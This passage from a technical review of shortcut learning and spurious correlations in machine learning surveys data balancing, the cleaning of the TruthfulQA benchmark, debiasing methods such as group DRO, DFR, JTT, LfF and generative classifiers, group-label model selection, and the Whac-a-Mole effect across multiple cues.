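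To balance the data, Compton and colleagues discarded healthy scans from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. Among the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45, but only 33 of these then did better than training on one hospital alone. Among the 61 settings where the added data had not hurt, balancing made performance worse in 26, probably because it discarded data. Balancing helped most when the two disease rates were far apart. Worst-group accuracy was often very low in any case, with a median of 16% for pneumonia.

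Discarded data is only part of the explanation, because a model can still gain from recognizing the hospital after disease rates are matched. Suppose a disease and one hospital's scanner both produce a similar shadow. With equal disease rates, the hospital alone does not help predict the disease. Once the model detects the shadow, however, signs that the scan came from that hospital make the disease less likely, because the scanner could be the cause. In theory, this can happen only when the image does not fully identify the hospital. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the models for that condition carried the least information about the hospital.

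Balancing a dataset does not guarantee that a model trained on it will be independent of the shortcut. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that balancing often does not remove the unwanted link from the causal structure of a task, and that it can interfere with regularization. They recommend working out that structure before balancing. Even when balancing works as planned, it may remove a cue that helps a model learn, as in the cases of shortcut saturation that Chou and Hoang found.

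### Cleaning a truthfulness benchmark

A test set is easier to clean than a training set, because the cleaning only has to stop models from using a cue to raise their scores. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) cleaned TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer.

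A simple classifier separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and an AUC of 0.715. It used only six surface features of each answer: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and the variety of vocabulary. It had no access to the question or the wording of the answer. The number of negations was the most useful feature.

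Their cleaning method, Audit-Prune, gives each question $i$ a score for how much its two answers reinforce the general pattern:

$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}| \quad \text{over features where } \Delta_{i,f} \text{ has the same sign as } \bar{\Delta}_f$$

Here $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature $f$, $\bar{\Delta}_f$ is the average difference across the dataset, and $\beta_f$ is the weight the classifier gives to the feature. If true answers generally contain more negations, a question whose true answer has many more negations than its false answer gets a high score. The program deletes the question with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then restores any deleted question that does not push the AUC above 0.53.

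This left 476 questions, on which the classifier's accuracy was 52.2% and its AUC 0.528. AFLite, adapted to keep the same number of questions, left an AUC of 0.603. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because it works directly on the six features used for the measurement, but it shows that a general filter can leave a specific cue partly in place. The 14 language models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned test as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

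Namjoo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using either the full or the cleaned question set, and tested them on 131 new questions whose surface cues pointed to the false answer. Training on the cleaned set gave higher accuracy for eight of the nine models, and the gain was statistically significant for five. With representations from Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, seven of the nine did slightly worse after cleaning, but no difference was statistically significant. Cleaning reduced the classifiers' reliance on the targeted cues but did not make them better at identifying true answers in general.

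Some of what Namjoo and colleagues removed from TruthfulQA may not have been spurious. Many of its questions ask about a misconception, so a true answer will often deny something. The six features also cover only some of the cues in the answers. Namjoo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small language model, trained on the answer options without the questions, reached 83% on the uncleaned test. The model may have used subtler cues, but it may also have recognized which statements were true.

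## Debiasing during training, with and without cue labels

Most training-time debiasing methods still need some human annotation. Group DRO needs group labels for every training example, while last-layer retraining needs them only for a small separate set. Other methods need someone to name a cue, and a few reportedly need only the ordinary labels.

### Group labels on every training example

Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If group $g$ has $n_g$ training examples, the objective is

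$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

An obvious way to do this is to find the worst group at each step and train on it, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable. They give each group a weight $q_g$, equal at first, and alternate between two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta_q L_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

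The first update shifts weight towards groups with a high loss, and the second is an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. In practice, the algorithm estimates the group losses from small batches of examples. If $\eta_q = 0.01$ and one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other group's grows by about 1% per step, or by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps.

The objective has no effect on a network that fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. This is why group DRO needs regularization. Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds was:

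| Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularization lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. When a network cannot fit all the training data, ERM fits the rare groups poorly, whereas group DRO fits them well and loses a little accuracy on the other groups. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the training images was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO.

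Small groups are still easier to overfit. Under the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test data than on training data in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%.

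A simpler method is to sample every group equally often. In the same search, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds. But on MultiNLI, with negation as the cue, it scored 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, even if one group is much harder to fit than another. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a problem in which no fixed weights achieve the best worst-group loss.

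Neither method can weight a group that has no examples. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed one of the four groups from the training set of Colored MNIST. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7% for ERM and 44.1% for group DRO. Their own method, SCER, scored 59.6%. It adds a penalty on the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that the last layer uses to make its prediction. From the mean embedding of each group, it estimates one direction in which the cue varies and another in which the label varies. In a simplified model with normally distributed embeddings, the worst-group error is typically

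$$E = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - c}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $s$ and $c$ measure how strongly the last layer relies on the cue and on the core feature. If the two are equal, the error is 50%. If $s = 1$ and $c = 3$, it is 16%. SCER lowers $s$ and raises $c$ directly, and the groups that remain are enough to estimate both directions.

### Group labels on a small separate set

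Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheaper method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the original data.
2. Take a small set of examples that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from each group.
3. Freeze every layer except the last, and retrain the last layer on this set.

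The third step is a logistic regression, which takes little computing time. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for DFR and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures are 88.3% for DFR and 88.9% for group DRO.

DFR can work only if the earlier layers have already learned the core feature. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey:

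| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks recognized birds on grey backgrounds almost equally well, whatever backgrounds they were trained on. Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds could tell the birds apart on grey. Its errors on ordinary images came mostly from how it weighted the bird and the background.

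These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have had good features for birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the top digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the last layer still recovered the harder feature well when the bottom image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but less well when it was a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in 99% of the examples or fewer, retraining worked well for all three. In many cases where networks ignore the complex feature in their predictions, as Shah and colleagues had found, they have still learned it but given it too little weight.

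This kind of retraining needs the balanced set. In Roder and Schweighofer's test without any mismatched backgrounds, it did worse than ERM. Useful features may well have been present, but the data provided no signal for weighting them more heavily in the last layer.

### A named cue or a human rationale

If somebody can name the cue but has not labelled the groups, a model that sees only the cue can take the place of the labels. For the artifacts in SNLI, this could be a hypothesis-only classifier. Product-of-experts training multiplies its probabilities $p_b$ by those of the main model, $p_m$, and rescales the result:

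$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_b(y \mid x)\, p_m(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p_b(y' \mid x)\, p_m(y' \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \hat{p}(y \mid x)$$

Training changes only the main model, which then makes predictions alone. The gradient on its score for the correct label has size $1 - \hat{p}(y \mid x)$, so the main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already gets right with confidence. For an untrained main model that gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3, the numbers are:

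| Bias-only probability of the correct label | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The method can cancel a skew exactly. Of the 2,381 SNLI pairs with "nobody", 2,368 are contradictions and 13 are not. In ordinary training, the contradictions push the untrained model's score for "contradiction" up by a total of 1,579, and the exceptions push it down by 4. If the bias-only model has learned the true frequency, 99.45%, the contradictions push the score up by $2{,}368 \times 0.0055 \approx 13$ and the exceptions push it down by $13 \times 0.9945 \approx 13$, so the word no longer gives the main model any overall push towards contradiction.

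The result depends on what the bias-only model captures. Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, used a related loss that gives less weight to examples a weak model finds easy. They applied it to a finished BERT model by searching for weights to switch off. One weak model was a two-layer version of BERT, which requires nobody to name a cue, and the other was a hypothesis-only classifier. They tested the results on MultiNLI, on HANS, and on entailed MultiNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis:

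| Weak model | MultiNLI | HANS | Entailed pairs with a negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Two-layer BERT | 82.2% | 67.9% | 74.0% |
| Hypothesis-only classifier | 82.9% | 64.3% | 79.0% |

The two-layer model helped most with word overlap but made the negation problem worse. The hypothesis-only classifier slightly improved results on negation. Both models lost some accuracy on MultiNLI itself, as is common with such methods.

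Annotators can also mark the words that should matter, known as a rationale, and training can penalize a model for attending to other words. Collecting rationales is expensive, so Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, simulated them with EZ-Reader, a model of how long people look at each word while reading. They added an attention layer on top of the language model and penalized the average squared difference between the layer's attention $\alpha_i$ and the simulated human attention $\alpha_i^h$, or $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\alpha_i - \alpha_i^h)^2$ for a text of $N$ words. They report better results on altered test data without a loss on familiar data, but their system also softens the training targets for examples with many suspect words, so the gain can't be attributed to the attention penalty alone. Reading time is also an imperfect guide to relevance, and a model can attend to a relevant word,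 such as "not" in an NLI pair, but still use it incorrectly.

### No labels for the cue

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Just Train Twice*, uses a model's own errors in place of group labels:

1. Train a first model with ERM, but stop after a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Make a new training set in which each of these examples appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
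4. Train a second model on this set with ERM, and use that model for predictions.

Stopping JTT's first stage early is essential because a network that fits all its training data leaves no errors to collect. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) identifies this overfitting as one way the stage can fail.

The list of errors can be useful even if it includes many images where the cue predicts the label. Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped ERM model was right on 86.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so it misclassified about 660. Only 240 training images have a mismatched background, so most of the errors were on images where the background matched the bird. If all 240 were among the errors and $\lambda$ were 10, mismatched images would rise from 5% of the training set to about 22%.

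Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

Learning from Failure (LfF), an earlier method by Nam and colleagues that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, trains two networks side by side. Each round has three steps:

1. Update the first network with a loss that exaggerates its bias, $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is its probability for the correct label. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. The network therefore concentrates on whatever it already finds easy.
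2. Weight each example by comparing the ordinary losses of the two networks, $\ell_B$ for the biased one and $\ell_D$ for the other:

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

3. Update the second network on the weighted examples.

Suppose the second network gives every correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.1 for a waterbird on land, the weights are 0.07 and 0.77, so the bird on land counts 11 times as much in the second network's training.

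Both methods assume that a network learns the cue first, so that its early errors mark the examples where the cue predicts the wrong label. The evidence on simplicity bias makes this plausible for many datasets, but neither method provides a way to check whether it holds for a given dataset.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use distances instead of errors. They take the embeddings from an ERM model and treat examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own class's as the ones where the cue misleads. They then adjust the embeddings to bring these examples and the rest of their class closer together. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 70.2% on CheXpert chest X-rays, where JTT reached 60.4% and ERM 31.2%. The method also assumes that the cue is strong enough to pull examples towards the wrong class, and Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge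 that it may not suit weaker cues.

### When errors mark the wrong examples

A mislabelled example can look the same to a debiasing method as one with a misleading cue. If somebody labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, the prediction of a network that relies on the background won't match the label, just as it wouldn't for a real waterbird on land. If 2% of the landbirds on land were mislabelled this way, there would be 70 of them, more than the 56 real waterbirds on land, and JTT would repeat both kinds of image equally often.

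On a version of Colored MNIST where a quarter of the labels are wrong, Park and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 4.1% for LfF, compared with 30.9% for ERM. The wrong labels plausibly contribute to LfF's low accuracy but cannot fully explain it, since JTT scored 65.2% on the same data.

Another failure occurs when most examples do not contain the cue. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, point out that standard benchmarks are unusual because every example has a value of the cue that predicts some label. Every Waterbirds image has a background, for instance. In two real datasets they examined, one of photos and one of criminal risk scores, only 8% and 15% of the examples had a strongly predictive cue. They varied this share in Colored MNIST and measured average accuracy on balanced test data:

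| Training data | ERM | LfF | LfF with shuffled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue in all examples | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Strong cue in few examples | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Weak cue in few examples | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| No cue | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

LfF helped only in the first case. When few examples contain the cue, the biased network trains mostly on examples without it and learns the digits themselves. LfF then gives the examples without the cue low weights because the biased network classifies them easily, although they are the best examples for learning the task.

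Kuang and colleagues fixed most of this by cutting the biased network's images into patches and shuffling them, which destroys a digit's shape but keeps its colour. The biased network can then learn little except the cue. In the last column, LfF does about as well as ERM when the cue is rare or absent and better when it is everywhere. The fix requires knowing that shape is the core feature instead of knowing what the cue is.

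Results on text are similar but less certain. On MultiNLI, where most hypotheses have no negation, Kuang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.0% for JTT and 76.4% for ERM. *Let Samples Speak* lists a similar score for JTT, 72.6%, but only 68.1% for ERM. Whether JTT helps on this dataset therefore depends on how well the researchers trained the ERM model.

### Generative classifiers

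All these methods train a network to predict the label from the input. A generative classifier instead learns what inputs with each label look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and picks the label that makes the input most probable:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from modern image and text generators. For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they had a language model read each possible label followed by the text, and chose the label that made the text most probable.

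They trained every model from scratch and used no group labels, even for choosing settings. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2% | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| LfF | 28.9% | 34.0% | 49.4% |
| JTT | 32.9% | 42.1% | 55.6% |
| DFR with balanced classes instead of groups | 31.6% | 68.9% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% |

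The proposed explanation is that generative classifiers avoid gradient starvation. They have to model the whole picture, including both the bird and the background, so they keep learning from examples where the cue works. On CivilComments, the ordinary model's gradient on these examples vanished quickly, while the generative model's did not.

Li and colleagues found that modelling the text given the label helped, and they also tested whether modelling the text would help an ordinary classifier. They trained the same text network to predict the text and then the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% from predicting the label alone.

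Generative classifiers have their own bias towards features that vary little within a class. In a toy problem with normally distributed data, a simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the cue after as few as 16 examples. When the core feature became four times as variable, the same classifier consistently did worse than an ordinary one. Generative classifiers are therefore likely to struggle with data like Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label more reliably than shape. On CivilComments, their overall accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ERM. The generative image classifiers are also too slow for most practical uses because they run a large network many times per image.

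### Two causal models with the same training data

As with the pictures of stars and moons, labelled examples alone are not enough to identify the core feature. Lin and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022, and two small causal models show why it holds.

Let the label $Y$ and two features, $A$ and $B$, each be +1 or −1. In the first world, $A$ causes the label, and the label affects $B$. In the second, $B$ causes the label, and the label affects $A$. Each effect agrees with its cause 80% of the time in the training data:

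| | Causal order | Accuracy from $A$ alone, new site | Accuracy from $B$ alone, new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | $A \rightarrow Y \rightarrow B$ | 80% | 20% |
| Second world | $B \rightarrow Y \rightarrow A$ | 20% | 80% |

At the new site, the link from the label to the feature it affects has changed, so the two agree only 20% of the time. The link from the cause to the label is the same everywhere. Therefore, $A$ is the core feature and $B$ is the cue in the first world, and the roles are reversed in the second.

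The training data are identical in both worlds. Either way, the probability of any combination is

$$P(A, Y, B) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times P(A \text{ and } Y \text{ agree or not}) \times P(Y \text{ and } B \text{ agree or not})$$

with 0.8 for each agreement and 0.2 for each disagreement. An algorithm that sees only these data must produce the same model in both worlds, however much data it has. Using both features does not help. When $A$ and $B$ agree at the new site, each label is equally likely. When they disagree, following $A$ is right 94% of the time in the first world and 6% in the second, and following $B$ is the reverse. The accuracy of any rule therefore averages 50% over the two worlds, and no rule can exceed 50% in both.

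If the training data included two sites where the shortcut feature relates differently to the class label, recording each example's site would make it possible to identify the shortcut. Researchers could check which feature keeps the same relation to the class label at both sites. Group labels help for the same reason, because they identify which feature to balance.

JTT and LfF get around the problem by assuming that a network learns the cue first. This assumption is reasonable for Waterbirds but not for every task. *Let Samples Speak* points out that methods treating simple features as spurious fail on Colored MNIST if the task changes from naming the digit to naming the colour. The images are the same, but colour is now the core feature.

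### Group labels used to choose the final model

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point, $\lambda$, learning rate and regularization strength by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and they found these labels essential for JTT and related methods. The validation set is much smaller than the training set (1,199 images versus 4,795 for Waterbirds), so fewer images need group labels, but someone must still know the cue to label them.

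Using group labels to choose the final model is common. Park and colleagues (November 2025) write that in their own comparisons "all methods ultimately rely on group information for final model selection". They chose each method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how a method would do if nobody had labelled the cue. *BiasEdit* (2026) describes a more serious problem. Some earlier work used the test set to choose the model, reporting the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on test examples where the cue misleads. One method that did best by this measure lost substantial accuracy on examples where the cue was right.

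Published tables can obscure whether a method uses group labels for validation. *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT's score of 86.7% on Waterbirds among methods that use no group labels in training or validation. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* lists the same score as depending on validation labels, which matches Liu and colleagues' description of JTT. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) avoids this confusion by marking label use in training separately from label use in tuning and early stopping.

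Group labels may account for much of JTT's success. In the table in *Let Samples Speak*, JTT beats ERM by 14.1 points on Waterbirds and 33.9 on CelebA. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's experiments without group labels, JTT leads by only 0.7 points on Waterbirds and trails by 8.4 on CelebA. Those experiments also used networks without pretraining, so the missing labels may not explain the whole difference.

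The amount and kind of tuning matter even for methods that explicitly use group labels. With the same type of pretrained network, Group DRO scores 91.4% on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' hyperparameter search and 78.6% in Park and colleagues' table.

Choosing models by worst-group accuracy is also less reliable when there are many groups. If a group has 50 validation examples and the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the lowest-scoring group may be lowest only by chance. In one setting with many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that choosing by plain accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy on the test set than choosing by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by the average accuracy of the three worst groups worked better in such settings, but it needs the same group labels.

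*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* adjusts a trained model only while it makes predictions, with no retraining and no cue or group labels at any stage. This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. These scores are far below those of DFR, which depend on group labels, but they are closer to what a developer could expect without knowing the cue.

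### The cue can remain inside the model

A model can improve in worst-group accuracy and still encode the cue. Ren and Xiong cite a 2021 finding by Mendelson and Belinkov that debiasing methods for language models, such as reweighting and product of experts, increase the information about the bias in the models' internal representations.

A model can need the cue to correct for it. Suppose a bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 99.9% whenever "nobody" appears, although only 99.45% of examples with the word are contradictions. In product-of-experts training, the main model can then lower the loss by making "nobody" count slightly against contradiction, which requires it to represent the word. This is one possible explanation, and others may apply to other methods.

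Image models can also retain the cue after debiasing. Park and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a network trained with group DRO on Waterbirds and found that images with the same label were still separated by background. DFR changes only the last layer, so the cue remains in the embeddings, and later retraining that layer on data with the old correlation can bring the shortcut back.

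## When only some of the cues are known

Researchers have tested most debiasing methods on datasets like Waterbirds, which has one planted cue. Real images contain many cues, and a model that stops using one may rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) names this effect after the arcade game in which another mole pops up when the player hits one.

### Two cues in one picture

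To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset. Each image shows a car on a background, with another object to its right, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, 95% of urban cars appear on urban backgrounds, such as alleys, and 95% appear next to urban objects, such as fire hydrants. Country cars appear on country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and next to country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. The two cues vary independently for each type of car, so both mismatch the car in only 0.25% of the images, about 20 of the 8,000.

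A network trained with ERM scored 97.6% on test images weighted to match the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. The last drop is far larger than the other two combined because a cue that agrees with the label can make up for one that does not.

Li and colleagues then tested four methods that use group labels, giving them labels for both cues or for only one. The table shows two of these methods, group DRO and one that discards examples until all labelled groups are the same size. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy relative to accuracy on images weighted like the training set.

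| Method | Labels for | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Neither cue | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both cues | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Equal-sized groups | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Equal-sized groups | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

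When given labels for only one cue, all four methods increased the loss from the other cue. But they reduced the loss when both cues were misleading, so someone who looked only at the hardest images would see an improvement.

Labelling every cue also has a drawback, because each additional two-valued cue doubles the number of groups. When both cues are labelled, making the groups the same size leaves only about 80 training images, and accuracy on images weighted like the training set falls to 71.1%.

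Methods that infer the groups from a model's early errors had the same problem. When JTT's first model trained for one epoch (one pass through the data), the loss from the background fell to 8.1 points, but the loss from the object rose to 13.3. With two epochs, the loss was 23.3 points from the background and 5.3 from the object. After one epoch, the ERM network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two, they matched each in about 71%. The cues that the errors reveal therefore depend on when training stops, and no single stopping point identifies both.

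Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, requires knowing which kinds of cue are present but not their values in each image. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, and another classifier sets each layer's weight. The accuracy losses on UrbanCars were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

### A watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues also found a cue in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many of its training photos of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photos in the validation set has one. To test for this shortcut, the team made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a transparent watermark on every image. On this copy, a standard network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

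Altering the texture of the training images made the network less reliant on texture, but it also increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. Altering the backgrounds had the same side effect. This is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a six-point change is only three images.

Larger models and more pretraining data do not reliably solve the problem. CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels but still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons from the watermark, and one of the web collections used to train it contains watermarked cartons. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 vision-language models without further training. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy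 on CelebA, where gender is the cue, and 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Curation may matter too. Models trained on one curated collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group, versus 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but the averages may also reflect other differences between the models.

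### A rule for partial coverage

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the Whac-a-Mole effect with a linear model. Each input has one core feature and several cues, which vary independently once the label is fixed. A cue is covered if editing the training data randomizes it regardless of the label. For example, replacing every background with a random one covers the background.

The salience of a feature is its pull on the model's decision. If the feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the training examples, its salience is

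$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Salience is 2.9 for a cue that is right 95% of the time and 1.4 for one that is right 80% of the time. This formula applies when every feature is sometimes wrong and data are plentiful. When the core feature and the uncovered cues are always right in training, salience is instead the square of the feature's size, as in the earlier two-number example.

In both cases, the model classifies a group correctly exactly when

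$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered cues}\\ \text{that agree}}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered cues}\\ \text{that mislead}}} s_j \;>\; 0$$

The left-hand side is the group's margin. Covered cues do not appear in it because the model gives them no weight. Suppose that the core feature has salience 2, cue A has 3 and cue B has 1.5:

| Covered cues | Neither misleads | Only A misleads | Only B misleads | Both mislead |
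|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| B | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With no cue covered, the model is right when only A misleads, because the core feature and B together outweigh A by 0.5. Covering B removes B's support, and the margin falls to −1. The lowest margin in the table rises from −2.5 to −1, but worst-group accuracy stays at zero, and the model now fails on two groups instead of one.

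Covering A alone makes every group correct. In general, the model classifies every group correctly if the core feature outweighs all the uncovered cues combined, so covering the most salient cues first is the quickest way to get there. Covering another cue can never lower the worst group's margin, because every uncovered cue already pushes that group toward the wrong answer. But it can lower the margin of any group that the cue was helping. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since background labels hurt accuracy on images where the background had been compensating for a misleading object.

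### How many bad edits a model can tolerate

An edit meant to change only a cue can also damage the core feature. An image editor that replaces the background might turn a waterbird into a landbird while the label stays the same. A validator, either a person or a program, checks the edits. Alavi uses the term "false accept" for a bad edit that passes this check.

If a share $\delta$ of the accepted edits are bad, the core feature agrees with the label less often in the edited data. The agreement falls from $p$ to $p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$, which lowers the core feature's salience. The model stays right in every group as long as $\delta$ is below

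$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p-1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

where $R$ is the total salience of the uncovered cues. In the example, a core salience of 2 means that $p = 0.881$. With A covered, only B remains, so $R = 1.5$ and $\sigma(R) = 0.818$. The tolerance is $(0.881 - 0.818)/0.762$, or about 8%. With both cues covered, $R = 0$ and the tolerance is 50%, the point at which the core feature no longer carries any information. With only B covered, the formula gives a negative number, since the model fails even when every edit is good.

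Unequal class sizes reduce the tolerance because the model is also biased towards the more common label. If 21% of the examples belong to the rarer class, the tolerance with both cues covered falls from 50% to 12%. Covering only A is then no longer enough, even with perfect edits.

If the core feature and the uncovered cues always predict the correct label in the original data, a single bad edit can ruin the model. Suppose watermarks are associated with waterbirds, and the edits cover only the background cue. A bad edit replaces a waterbird with a landbird but keeps the watermark and the label "waterbird". In the linear model, this input is identical to a genuine landbird with a watermark, except for the background. A model that fits the bad edit must therefore misclassify the genuine landbird.

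In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, one bad edit drove worst-group accuracy from 100% to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights helped. The model tolerated no bad edits at a penalty strength of 0.001, up to five at 0.01, and up to 30 at 0.1.

### Tests on deep networks

Alavi tested the theory on a version of Waterbirds with two cues. In the training set, the background matched the bird 95% of the time, and the presence or absence of a watermark matched it 90% of the time. The edits were exact because a program had assembled each image from separate parts.

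| Covered cues | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Covering either cue alone lowered accuracy when the other was misleading, and worst-group accuracy rose with each additional cue covered. Stronger pretrained networks did better under ERM, where worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% for the smallest network to 85.4% for a large CLIP model, but all six networks still relied on the cues to some extent.

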